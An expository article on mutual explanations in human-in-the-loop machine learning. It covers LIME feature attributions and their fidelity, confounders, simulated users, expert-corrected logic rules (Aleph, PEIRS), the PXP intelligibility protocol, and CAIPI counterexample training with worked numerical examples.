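# Mutual explanations in human-in-the-loop machine learning and their missing contextual information

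## Classifiers, local explanations and learning from a person's corrections

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people help train a model, for instance by labelling examples or correcting outputs. In some methods, each prediction comes with an explanation, the person corrects both, and the corrected explanation changes the model. Researchers call this exchange a mutual explanation. Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid (2022), in *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*, objected that these exchanges mostly lack contextual information, because the explanation lists single words and leaves out the links between them.

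In an example from their paper, a program has to file a Reuters report under a subject such as "coffee", "ship", "trade" or "interest". The report announces that the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, a US agency, has changed the rates on its short-term discount notes, and the program correctly files it under "interest". A person in charge of the program would still want to know why it chose that subject, since a program can reach the right subject for a reason that fails on the next report.

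### How the program learns to sort

A program of this kind, called a classifier, takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. A training procedure fits its rules to training data, here reports and the subjects people gave them, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Developers then measure its accuracy on reports held out from training.

Labelling takes time and money. Active learning tries to save both by letting the program pick the examples that a person should label next. In a typical set-up, Kiefer and colleagues took 7,857 Reuters reports on the ten largest subjects, gave the classifier labels for 1 per cent (about 79 reports), left 79 per cent in an unlabelled pool and kept the rest for testing. In each of 200 rounds, the program picked the pool report with the highest uncertainty, $1 - P(\hat{y}\mid x)$, where $P(\hat{y}\mid x)$ is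 the probability of the most likely subject $\hat{y}$ for report $x$. A report with "interest" at 0.95 scores 0.05 and stays in the pool, while one with "interest" at 0.40 and "trade" at 0.35 scores 0.60 and is a good candidate for a label. Each new label joins the training data, and the classifier trains again.

Large language models have not made active learning obsolete. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language technology. Of the 138 who had at some point run short of labelled data, 94 per cent agreed that the shortage remains a limiting factor. Among 33 recent active-learning projects, uncertainty was the usual criterion for picking examples, and most of the classifiers were small language models. The survey team had invited hundreds of people who publish on active learning, so the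 answers are probably somewhat biased in its favour.

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, pointed out that in ordinary active learning the annotator supplies labels without learning what the model relies on or what the labels have changed. For example, someone who labels the Bank Board report "interest" confirms the classifier's answer but does not learn how the classifier reached it.

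### Explaining a single prediction

A global explanation describes a classifier's behaviour across all inputs. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rule for approving a loan request if the salary exceeds 50,000 and the applicant is over 24. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as filing the Bank Board report under "interest". The most common form is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for how much it influenced the prediction.

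Kiefer and colleagues show these numbers for the Bank Board report: "rate" 0.157, "rates" 0.113, "discount" 0.035, "bank" 0.026 and "term" 0.014, followed by "federal", "short" and "follows", each below 0.005. The two forms of "rate" make up about three quarters of the total.

The numbers come from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of its many variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only has to run the classifier on texts it generates, without access to the classifier's internals.

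LIME first represents the report as a list of its distinct words, each marked 1 for "present". It then makes thousands of copies, changing randomly chosen 1s to 0s and deleting those words from the text. The number of deletions is also random, so some copies lose a word or two and others lose most of the report. LIME runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "interest". If that probability tends to drop in the copies without "rate", the word was supporting the prediction.

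To turn this tendency into numbers, LIME fits a simple model to the recorded outputs. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the original report, $z$ for an altered copy and $z'$ for the copy's row of switches. The simple model is linear: $g(z') = w \cdot z' + b$, with one weight in $w$ for each word and a constant $b$. LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

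The first term, the local loss, sums the squared differences between the classifier's output and the simple model's output. Each squared difference is weighted by $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, which decreases as the distance $D$ between the copy and the original report grows; $\sigma$ sets how fast it decreases. The second term penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite when more than $K$ words have nonzero weights, and zero otherwise, so the explanation can name at most $K$ words. Their program approximates the solution by first selecting $K$ words and then fitting their weights by least squares.

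A weight of 0.157 for "rate" therefore means that, near this report, the word's presence adds about 0.157 to the simple model's estimate of the probability of "interest". A word with a negative weight would lower the estimate. The weights describe how this classifier behaves around this text and carry no information about how interest rates relate to discount notes. The classifier may still use a word that is missing from the list, because the list is limited to $K$ words.

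### Fidelity

The list describes $g$, but its reader wants to know about $f$. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local fidelity, a good match near one input, arguing that a fully faithful explanation of a complex model would have to be the model itself.

An invented example shows how fidelity can fail. Suppose a classifier gives "interest" a probability of 0.9 when "discount" and "rate" both occur and 0.5 in every other case. With the four combinations weighted equally, the best linear model starts at 0.4 and adds 0.2 for each word. It estimates 0.8 for both words, 0.6 for either one alone and 0.4 for neither, each off by 0.1. The explanation would show each word raising the probability by 0.2 on its own, but in this classifier neither word raises it without the other.

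One measure of the mismatch is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the simple model reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect fit and about 0.67 in the invented example. Kiefer and colleagues found an average $R^2$ of 0.864 for LIME on Reuters reports, with an average gap of 0.0195 between the two models' outputs on the reports themselves. In an earlier test of fidelity, Ribeiro and colleagues trained product-review classifiers that could use at most ten words from each review, so the words behind each prediction were known. LIME recovered over 90 per cent of those words on average. This is a good result, but the classifiers were much simpler than the ones that people need explained.

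Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs on the same report can also produce different lists. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times for each prediction and kept the words that came up most often. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes LIME as still popular despite its documented instability across repeated runs.

A deeper problem is that the altered copies can be unlike real text. Without "rates", "bank" and "discount", the Bank Board report begins "The Federal Home Loan Board adjusted the on its short term notes as follows". The classifier was trained on real reports, which did not determine how it should classify a text like this, yet LIME treats the output as evidence like any other. Kiefer (2023), in *Human-centered Interactions with Text Classifiers*, attributes the problem to deleting words independently of each other, which breaks the links between them and produces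 unlikely texts from which people may draw the wrong conclusions. Kiefer's own variant, topicLIME, removes related words together. LIME's weighting by closeness helps a little, since copies with fewer changes count for more.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explained in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, on inputs unlike the training data, a model's output depends partly on arbitrary factors such as the random numbers used to start its training, and that these factors also affect the explanation. Their argument also applies to tests that evaluate explanations by removing features. A high $R^2$ has a similar weakness, because it measures how well the linear model fits the classifier's outputs on mostly broken texts.

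In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) keep some words of a sentence fixed and have a language model replace the others instead of leaving gaps, so that each altered copy reads like normal prose. They tested the method on 150 sentences by comparing its weights with the words human annotators had marked as important. On film reviews it scored 0.681, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was 34 per cent higher than ordinary LIME, which puts ordinary LIME at about 0.51, barely above chance.

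The test measures agreement with people, so this is not quite the gain in fidelity that the paper presents. If a classifier relies on a word that no sensible person would mark, a faithful explanation has to name that word, and will score lower for it.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Classifiers can rely on words that are irrelevant to the subject. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in a collection of internet newsgroup messages. It classified 94 per cent of the held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation for one of its predictions listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

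"Posting" is a confounder, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. When the classifier correctly labels a post as atheism because of its header, the prediction is right for the wrong reasons. Accuracy on held-out posts cannot reveal this fault, because those posts came from the same newsgroups and had the same headers. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore collected 819 web pages for each class and tested the classifier on them. Its accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading features by hand, did worse on the newsgroup posts (88.6 per cent) but better on the web pages (69.0 per cent).

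Ordinary active learning can't fix this. The person confirms that the post is about atheism, but the label was already correct, so the classifier goes on using the header. The fault is visible only in the explanation, where people can find it. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations from both classifiers side by side, with 100 workers for each version of the test. Most picked the classifier that did better on the web pages, even though the other had the higher held-out score.

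By this standard, the Bank Board report's classification looks fine, since "rate" and "discount" are sensible reasons to file a report under "interest". But this judgment is reliable only if the list describes the classifier accurately. Otherwise, the person may approve of reasons the classifier does not use, or correct a fault it does not have.

### Programs that stand in for the person

Most experiments on correcting explanations use a simulated user, a program that answers in place of the human corrector. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) explains that studies with real people are expensive and slow, and that they are hard to repeat because participants tire and learn as they go. An active-learning experiment with 200 rounds, several methods and more than one dataset would need thousands of human judgements.

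These programs usually work from an answer key. For newsgroup posts, Teso and Kersting used a statistical procedure to mark about a fifth of the words as relevant. Their simulated user then rejected every word in an explanation that was not on the list. They admit in a footnote that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy, especially from non-experts. Kiefer and colleagues took their key from the weights of another classifier trained on all the labelled data. That classifier scored 0.80 out of 1 on the Reuters reports, so their simulated expert was sometimes wrong, though not because of fatigue or confusion.

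A test of this kind can show that a method makes good use of correct feedback, but not that people would give such feedback. Evidence on how much simulated users differ from real ones comes from a related field, the testing of customer-service assistants, where language models now often play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, they volunteered complete information early, and the assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United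 States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users made an assistant look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones.

Simulation can still be useful for training. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant trained with imperfect simulated users learned strategies for asking questions that carried over to real people. However, people answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, an effect the simulation had not been designed to capture.

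The answer keys in correction experiments are much cruder than these simulators, and the most important difference for the objection about missing context is that they ignore the text around a word. A person who finds "term" in the list for the Bank Board report has to work out whether it belongs to "short term notes" or to something unrelated to interest, and may get it wrong if they see only the list. The program looks the word up in the answer key, so its answer is the same with or without the surrounding text. An experiment with this kind of simulated user therefore cannot detect any harm that missing context does to a person's judgement.

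## What makes an exchange of explanations mutual

Teso and Kersting's simulated user could only strike words from an explanation. The idea of a mutual explanation comes from a medical project in which experts needed to express more than that. Schmid and Finzel (2020), in *Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine*, extended a rule-learning program so that doctors could ask for its reasons in words and correct both its classification and those reasons.

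Mutual explanation has been defined as a cooperative, interactive and incremental exchange of information between people and machines, meant to improve their joint performance. *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* (Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid, 2020) restates this definition and describes the loop. A model classifies a new case and shows the class to the expert, who accepts it or asks for an explanation. The expert then accepts the explanation or corrects it, and the correction limits what the model may learn next.

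Such an exchange has to meet four conditions:

- The model gives a reason for its prediction.
- The person can reject part of that reason and keep the rest.
- The correction changes the model, and with it the model's behaviour on other cases.
- The changed model explains itself again, so that the person can see what the correction did.

The goal of the exchange is better performance, but an exchange can be fully mutual without achieving it. A mistaken expert, for example, can make the classifier worse.

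A machine should receive explanations as well as give them, because making its own explanations clearer would not make it respond to a person's objections. The 2022 paper *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* compares a model that explains itself but ignores objections to a car that shows its speed as 212,085 furlongs per fortnight (about 127 km/h) and does nothing when the driver brakes.

Michael (2021), in *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution*, argues that a machine can give explanations suited to its user only if somebody has supplied it with such explanations, by programming or training. That is true, but that person could be a developer who finished work long before the user arrived. Michael's example of a phone assistant makes a better case for having the user explain. A user complains that the assistant should have blocked a call because it came during a work meeting.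 That reason in effect labels every future call during a work meeting, whereas answering "wrong" would have labelled only one call.

### A rule about tumours

The stage of a colon tumour depends partly on how deeply it has grown into the surrounding tissue. A tumour that stays within the mucosa, the gut's inner lining, is less serious than one that has grown through the muscle into the fat beyond. In Schmid and Finzel's example, a program has to recognise scans of the second kind, which are classed as pT3.

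Their system uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. It needs two kinds of input. The examples are scans that belong to pT3 (positive) and scans that do not (negative). The background knowledge consists of facts about each scan, such as which tissues it contains, and definitions of relations, such as when one tissue touches another. From these the program might learn

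$$\text{pT3}(S) \leftarrow \text{contains}(S,T) \wedge \text{tumour}(T),$$

which means that scan $S$ is pT3 if it contains some tissue $T$ and $T$ is a tumour.

The underlying program is Aleph (A Learning Engine for Proposing Hypotheses), which derives rules from background knowledge and examples, as Finzel explained in *Learning Expressive First Order Rules* (2019). Aleph picks a positive example and combines the facts that apply to it into one very long rule. It then searches shorter rules made from parts of that one, normally scoring each by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones. It keeps the best rule, sets aside the positive examples that rule covers, and repeats the process with the rest. A scan is classified as pT3 if any of the resulting rules applies to it.

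Suppose scans A and B are pT3 and each shows a tumour touching fat, while scan C shows only healthy tissue. The rule "contains a tumour" separates these three scans perfectly, so Aleph gains nothing by looking for a longer rule. But the rule would wrongly classify a new scan D, which shows a tumour in the mucosa and no fat, as pT3.

Suppose the expert corrects only the label. D becomes a negative example and the old rule no longer fits, but at least two others do: "contains a tumour and contains fat" and "contains a tumour that touches fat". The labels give no grounds for choosing between them. If the search returns the first, shorter rule, the program will misclassify a scan in which a layer of intact muscle separates the tumour from the fat.

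An expert who corrects the explanation removes this ambiguity by adding that the tumour must touch fat. The system turns the statement into a constraint on its next search, under which no rule for pT3 is acceptable unless it contains that condition. Aleph searches again and returns

$$\text{pT3}(S) \leftarrow \text{contains}(S,T) \wedge \text{tumour}(T) \wedge \text{contains}(S,F) \wedge \text{fat}(F) \wedge \text{touches}(T,F).$$

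The constraint still applies after scan D has been dealt with. For the constraint to work, someone must already have defined "touches", because the expert can correct the rule only with terms from the background knowledge.

This explanation differs from LIME's list of weighted words in two ways that matter for the objection about missing context. It states how the tumour and the fat are related, whereas a list would name only "tumour" and "fat" and the reader would have to guess the relation. And since the explanation is the rule itself, applied to one scan, nobody has to check the fidelity of a second, simpler model. That advantage shrinks when the labels come from a neural network, which Bruckert and colleagues also allow for, because the rules then only approximate the network, and the expert's constraint changes the rules but not the network.

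Bruckert and colleagues cite evidence that experts find it easier to explain why one example belongs to a class than to describe the whole class. This is a good reason to collect corrections case by case instead of asking a pathologist to write the rules for pT3 at the start.

### Corrections in opposite directions

Adding a condition to a rule can only shrink the set of scans it covers. If $\text{cov}(r)$ is the set of scans covered by rule $r$, then for any condition $c$

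$$\text{cov}(r \wedge c) \subseteq \text{cov}(r).$$

The rule "contains a tumour" was over-general because it covered scans outside the class, and adding a condition fixed it. An over-specific rule misses scans that belong to the class. For example, if the tumours in the training scans all happened to be large, the program might learn to require a large tumour that touches fat. The expert would then have to forbid the condition "large", because adding another condition would make the rule miss even more scans.

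Some rules need both corrections. The rule "contains a large tumour" wrongly includes large tumours in the mucosa and misses small ones that have reached the fat. An expert who sees only one of these errors will correct only that one.

The two kinds of constraint also affect the search differently. Once a candidate rule contains a forbidden condition, every longer rule built from it contains the condition too, so the program can discard them all at once. A candidate that lacks a required condition may still gain it later, so the program has to keep extending that candidate.

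Other systems give the user fewer options. Müller, März and colleagues (2022), in *An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control*, built a demonstrator on 7,348 images of cast metal parts. A neural network finds the flaws in each part, and Aleph learns rules for classifying the part as defective or not based on the flaws' size, position and shape. The user can accept or reject the classification and each reason for it, but can't add a missing reason.

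When a user agrees that a part is defective but rejects the reason, the system creates an artificial part that has only the rejected combination of properties, labels it "ok" and adds it to the training data. This penalizes the rejected rule in later searches but does not forbid it. Müller and colleagues ran Aleph with a noise value of 10, which lets an acceptable rule cover up to ten negative examples, so one artificial part might not be enough to eliminate a rule that otherwise scores well.

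Aleph learned its first rules from 86 labelled images in under ten seconds, so speed is not an obstacle. Because the researchers had assigned the labels more or less arbitrarily, the rules' 98 per cent accuracy does not indicate how well the system would judge real castings.

### Evidence from a pathology laboratory

Schmid and Finzel tested their own system only on a small artificial data set. Such a test can show that constraints steer the search towards the intended rule, but not whether pathologists would notice the missing condition or know if a rule was too general or too specific.

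The best evidence from real experts is much older than the term "mutual explanation". *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) recounts the history of PEIRS, a program from the early 1990s that interpreted chemical pathology reports. PEIRS explained each conclusion by showing the sequence of rules that had led to it. A pathologist with no programming experience read the sequence and corrected it where it was wrong, and the program turned each correction into a new or altered rule.

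PEIRS started with about 200 rules and had 950 after about 120 working days. By then both its conclusion and its reasons were right about 92 per cent of the time, and the laboratory was using it for around 500 reports a day. A commercial successor that learned the same way remained in use until October 2022, handling about 8,000 reports a day.

PEIRS had no comparison group, so these figures can't separate the benefit of correcting reasons from the benefit of correcting conclusions. They do show that an expert will keep correcting a machine's reasons for months as part of ordinary work, at least when the reasons are rules whose conditions are displayed together.

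### A protocol for two-way intelligibility

Baskar and colleagues wanted to tell from the record of an exchange whether each side could make sense of the other. Their Predict and Explain Protocol (PXP) treats both the person and the machine as agents that have their own model of the subject, make predictions, explain them and can learn. One agent starts a session about a single case by sending its prediction and explanation. The other compares them with its own and replies with a tag and its current prediction and explanation.

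| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | RATIFY | REFUTE or REVISE |
| **Predictions differ** | REFUTE or REVISE | REJECT |

REVISE means that the agent has learned from the message and that its new prediction and explanation both agree with the ones it received. If learning brings only partial agreement, the tag is REFUTE.

A session is intelligible to an agent if that agent's replies include at least one RATIFY or REVISE and no REJECT. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both agents. A typical correction in PEIRS is two-way intelligible because the machine opens, the pathologist refutes, the machine revises and the pathologist ratifies. A session in which the machine teaches the person is also two-way intelligible if the person revises and the machine ratifies. If the machine gets the right answer by luck and explains it with gibberish,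 the person refutes the explanation and leaves, so the session is intelligible to neither.

Two-way intelligibility describes a single session, and two agents who agree from the start can achieve it by ratifying each other, with no correction and no change to either model. Mutual explanation differs because it requires that a correction be possible and have an effect.

The definition also tends not to separate understanding from agreement. Baskar and colleagues apply it to a study in which a senior radiologist assessed a program's explanations for 30 chest X-rays. For one image, the program gave five probabilities as its reasons for ruling out Covid. The radiologist objected that the explanation did not mention an opacity in the right upper lobe consistent with the disease. The radiologist must have understood the explanation to make that objection. Yet under the definition, only the 17 explanations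 that the radiologist ratified were intelligible, and the 11 refuted ones count as failures along with the 2 rejected ones. Baskar and colleagues concede the point in a note on mathematical proofs, where a single REFUTE could come from a reader who found a mistake or from one who could not follow the proof.

REJECT causes a similar difficulty. The expert who looks at scan D disputes both the class and the reason, which calls for REJECT under the table. Once one agent has rejected, only further REJECTs can follow until somebody closes the session, so Schmid and Finzel's example would end before the expert's correction could lead to a revision. When Baskar and colleagues describe PEIRS, however, they count it as a refutation even if the pathologist disputes both parts. *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues,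 2024) presents a later version of the protocol for conversations with language models, which allows REJECT only after the two sides have exchanged a minimum number of messages.

The most important assumption for missing context is that the two agents are "compatible", meaning they always make the same judgment about whether two explanations agree. Under this assumption, a person who receives a REVISE can only ratify it. But Baskar and colleagues also give examples in which the person refutes one revision after another, which can happen only if the two agents judge agreement differently.

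A program can check whether two explanations are equivalent if they are logical rules, but the same list of words can easily have a different meaning on each side. A person may approve of "term" in the explanation for the Bank Board report because it belongs to "short term notes", while the classifier responds to "term" wherever it occurs. Each side would ratify the other's explanation, and the session would count as two-way intelligible despite the misunderstanding.

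### Borderline cases

The radiologist's assessment of the Covid program is a clear case of one-way explanation. The program gave reasons and the radiologist wrote specific corrections, but the program had no way to use those corrections. People can understand one-way explanations, and 17 of the 30 explanations pass the test for one-way intelligibility, but none is part of a mutual exchange.

In active learning with labels alone, the person changes the model over repeated rounds without ever seeing a reason for its predictions. Displaying an explanation next to each example is not enough to make the process mutual, because a person who can reply only with a label cannot accept one reason and reject another.

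People sometimes write down their reasons before any model exists. Baskar and colleagues discuss drug-design research that took chemists' knowledge, such as which ring structures and functional groups a molecule contains, encoded it in logical form, and used it to train neural networks. This knowledge improved one type of network on 71 of 73 data sets and another type on 63. The human explanations affected the models, but the chemists could not understand the resulting networks and had no machine explanation to correct. Teso and colleagues distinguish between explanations that people give from scratch and those that start from the machine's explanation. Only the second kind can address a mistake that a particular model has made. Reasons collected in advance can still begin a mutual exchange if the trained model later produces an explanation and the same people correct it.

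A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer may eventually change the model, if the company uses such ratings in training. It does not make the exchange mutual, because it applies to the whole answer and doesn't show whether the user disliked the conclusion, one of the reasons or the tone. It would also be an invalid reply in PXP, where only the message that opens a session may leave out the prediction or the explanation.

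A one-sided exchange is hardest to recognise when the system accepts corrections but never changes. Baskar and colleagues describe an "obdurate machine" that answers every refutation with one of its own, so the person can at least see that it has not changed. An interface that acknowledges corrections without using them is worse because the person cannot see this, and its designers may not know it either. Slany (2025), in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, describes "catastrophic feedback forgetting", in which training includes the person's corrections but gives them too little weight to visibly affect the model's predictions. Teso and colleagues list "always honoring feedback" among the principles of explanatory debugging, an earlier approach to correcting models through their explanations, because users whose feedback has no effect may stop giving it.

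A system can also change too narrowly. Suppose it memorises the expert's answer for scan D and treats every other scan as before. When the expert opens scan D again, the class and the reason are both right, and a PXP session about that scan would record a revision followed by a ratification. The expert can find the fault only by trying another scan with a tumour in the mucosa.

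## How a corrected explanation changes the model

Aleph can apply an expert's correction directly, because its model is a set of rules and a constraint can require or forbid a condition in a rule. Most classifiers have no such rules. A neural network or a linear text classifier consists of numerical weights, which change only through training, so developers have to turn a correction into something that affects training, such as extra examples or an added penalty.

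### The CAIPI loop

Teso and Kersting chose additional examples. They use the name explanatory interactive learning for training in rounds, in which the model shows a prediction with its explanation and the person may correct both. Their algorithm is called CAIPI, because its explanations come from LIME and caipirinhas are made out of limes. It starts with a small labelled set $L$, a pool of unlabelled examples $U$ and a limit on the number of rounds:

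1. Fit the classifier $f$ to $L$.
2. Pick an example $x$ from $U$, usually one about which the classifier is uncertain.
3. Predict its label, $\hat{y} = f(x)$, and compute an explanation.
4. Show the person the example, the prediction and the explanation.
5. Collect the correct label $y$ and a correction $C$ of the explanation.
6. Turn $C$ into counterexamples, which are extra training examples designed to change what the model relies on.
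7. Add $(x, y)$ and the counterexamples to $L$, and remove $x$ from $U$.
8. Fit $f$ again, and return to step 2 until the rounds run out or the classifier is good enough.

If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person corrects nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right label and does not change the explanation. The person corrects the explanation only when the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong.

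Teso and Kersting skip the explanations of wrong predictions because they regard them as necessarily wrong too. Some of those explanations would still be worth correcting. If the newsgroup classifier files a post about Christianity under atheism because of the header word "Posting", rejecting that word would be useful. The loss from skipping the explanation is limited, though, since the corrected label already gives the classifier an example in which "Posting" does not go with atheism.

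The correction is a set of features,

$$C = \{\, j : |w_j| > 0 \text{ and the person believes that feature } j \text{ is irrelevant} \,\},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the explanation. The person can choose only from the features on the list and can say only that they should not count. Feedback of this kind is a destructive correction. It cannot add a missing reason, or object that a word counts in the wrong direction. Teso and Kersting allow for corrections of direction and relative importance in principle, but their experiments use only irrelevance.

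For every feature in $C$, CAIPI makes $c$ copies of the example, changes that feature in each copy and keeps the label. The new value can be random, a fixed alternative or a value from another training example of the same class. Using a value from the same class is a poor choice when there is a strong confounder. For example, if every horse photograph has the same tag in the corner, replacing the tag with one from another horse photograph changes nothing.

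If a person rejects "term" in the explanation for the Bank Board report, CAIPI adds copies of the report without that word, still correctly labelled "interest". But somebody might misread the list and reject "discount", a useful word. The copies without "discount" would also be correctly labelled. CAIPI cannot detect the mistake, and the classifier would learn to rely less on "discount". Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight when corrections are likely to be noisy, but this also weakens the good corrections.

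### A correction worked through

A classifier with two features and no constant shows how a counterexample changes the weights. Its score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it is trained on one positive example, $(1, 1)$. Training finds the weights with the smallest $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ that give this example a score of at least 1. Support vector machines, a common type of classifier, follow the same principle. The resulting weights are $(0.5, 0.5)$, because the data favour neither feature.

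The person says that feature 2 is irrelevant, and CAIPI adds the counterexample $(1, 0)$ with the same label. The weights must now satisfy $w_1 + w_2 \geq 1$ and $w_1 \geq 1$, and the smallest weights that do are $(1, 0)$. An input with only the irrelevant feature, $(0, 1)$, used to score 0.5 and now scores 0.

Teso and Kersting give the general reason. If two examples differ only in the rejected feature and both score exactly 1, that feature makes no difference to the score, so its weight must be 0. Examples that score above 1 do not restrict the weights in this way. Suppose the training data also include a fainter positive example, $(0.4, 0.4)$, which raises the initial weights to $(1.25, 1.25)$. The counterexample $(1, 0)$ then already scores 1.25, so adding it doesn't change the weights, and feature 2 keeps its full weight. Correcting the fainter example would have worked, because its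 counterexample, $(0.4, 0)$, moves the weights to $(2.5, 0)$.

Irrelevant features that occur together cause a different problem. "Posting" and "Host", for example, both come from newsgroup headers. Take the example $(1, 1, 1)$, in which only feature 1 is relevant. The smallest weights are one third each. The person rejects features 2 and 3, and CAIPI, which by definition changes one feature per copy, adds $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$. The smallest weights are now

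$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

The relevant feature has gained weight, but the two irrelevant features have lost none, because one of them still supports the prediction in each copy. A single copy without either of them, $(1, 0, 0)$, would have reduced both weights to 0. Even an accurate correction can therefore fail if the system lacks information about which features work together, and a list of separately weighted words does not contain it. In their main image experiment, Teso and Kersting avoided the problem by randomising all the marked pixels at once.

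### Experiments with CAIPI

That experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Teso and Kersting planted a confounder, a patch of 4 × 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner. Its shade depended on the class in the training images and was random in the test images. They then trained a simple neural network with different numbers of counterexamples:

| Counterexamples per training image | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
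|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| One | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| Three | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| Five | 92.4% | 85.8% |

Training accuracy fell because the patch no longer indicated the class, while test accuracy rose because the network had to use the clothes to predict it.

The corrections came from a simulated user who knew exactly where the patch was. They were not added in rounds. Every training image had its counterexamples from the start, so counterexamples made up at least half of the training data. A person who corrected 100 images, with five counterexamples each, would add only 500 images to tens of thousands. The experiment shows that enough counterexamples can remove most of a confounder's effect, but it does not test whether a person could make enough corrections to do so.

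Another of their experiments did run in rounds. It used images of 5 × 5 pixels in four possible colours. An image was positive if its four corners had the same colour, or if the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Teso and Kersting used only images for which both rules held or neither did, so the labels fitted both rules equally well. A simulated user then picked one rule and rejected every highlighted pixel that the rule did not use.

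The same flawless corrections affected two classifiers differently. A support vector machine that kept the sum of its squared weights small hardly responded to them. One that kept the sum of the absolute weights small moved clearly towards the corner rule when the corrections favoured it, and learned the top-row rule faster when they favoured that one. Squaring penalises large weights heavily, which encourages a classifier to spread its weight over many features, and the first machine could satisfy the counterexamples while still using both rules.

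The explanations in this experiment also lacked context in Kiefer and colleagues' sense. The classifier's features were comparisons, such as whether pixel 1 has the same colour as pixel 5, but the explanation highlighted single pixels without showing which pixels the classifier compared. This might have confused a person, but the simulated user did not need the comparisons because it had a list of the right pixels.

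On newsgroup posts, corrections steadily improved the match between LIME's explanations and the words marked as relevant. The simulated user took its corrections from those same words, which weakens this result.

Real people took part only in a study of trust. Seventeen students from a deep learning course watched a program learn to classify images of 3 × 3 pixels, where an image was positive if its two top corners were white. Each student saw three sessions with the same images, predictions and labels. The first had no explanations. In the second, the explanations settled on the two top corners from the fourth round on, and in the third they never did. Six students thought the program had learned the correct rule in the first session, 11 in the second and 2 in the third. The counts for those who thought it had learned to classify correctly were 11, 13 and 5. The students evidently paid attention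 to the explanations, but they corrected nothing, so the study did not measure the quality of people's corrections.

That quality is likely to vary during training. Teso and Kersting (2018) warned in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, an earlier version of the paper, that the first explanations can be arbitrarily bad because the model has learned so little. Such explanations offer plenty to correct, but they can also draw the person's attention to irrelevant parts of the example. Teso and Kersting therefore recommended showing explanations only after some initial rounds.

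### Penalising reliance on marked features

Instead of adding examples, developers can change what training tries to minimise. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed this in 2017 under the name "right for the right reasons" (RRR). The person marks the irrelevant features of each example, and training penalises the model for being sensitive to them. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, give the formula as

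$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2} +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In it, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model assigns to that class. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person has marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's output changes when that feature changes slightly. The third term keeps the model's weights $\theta_i$ small. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the second and third terms, and Ross and colleagues advised choosing $\lambda_1$ so that the first two terms have similar sizes.

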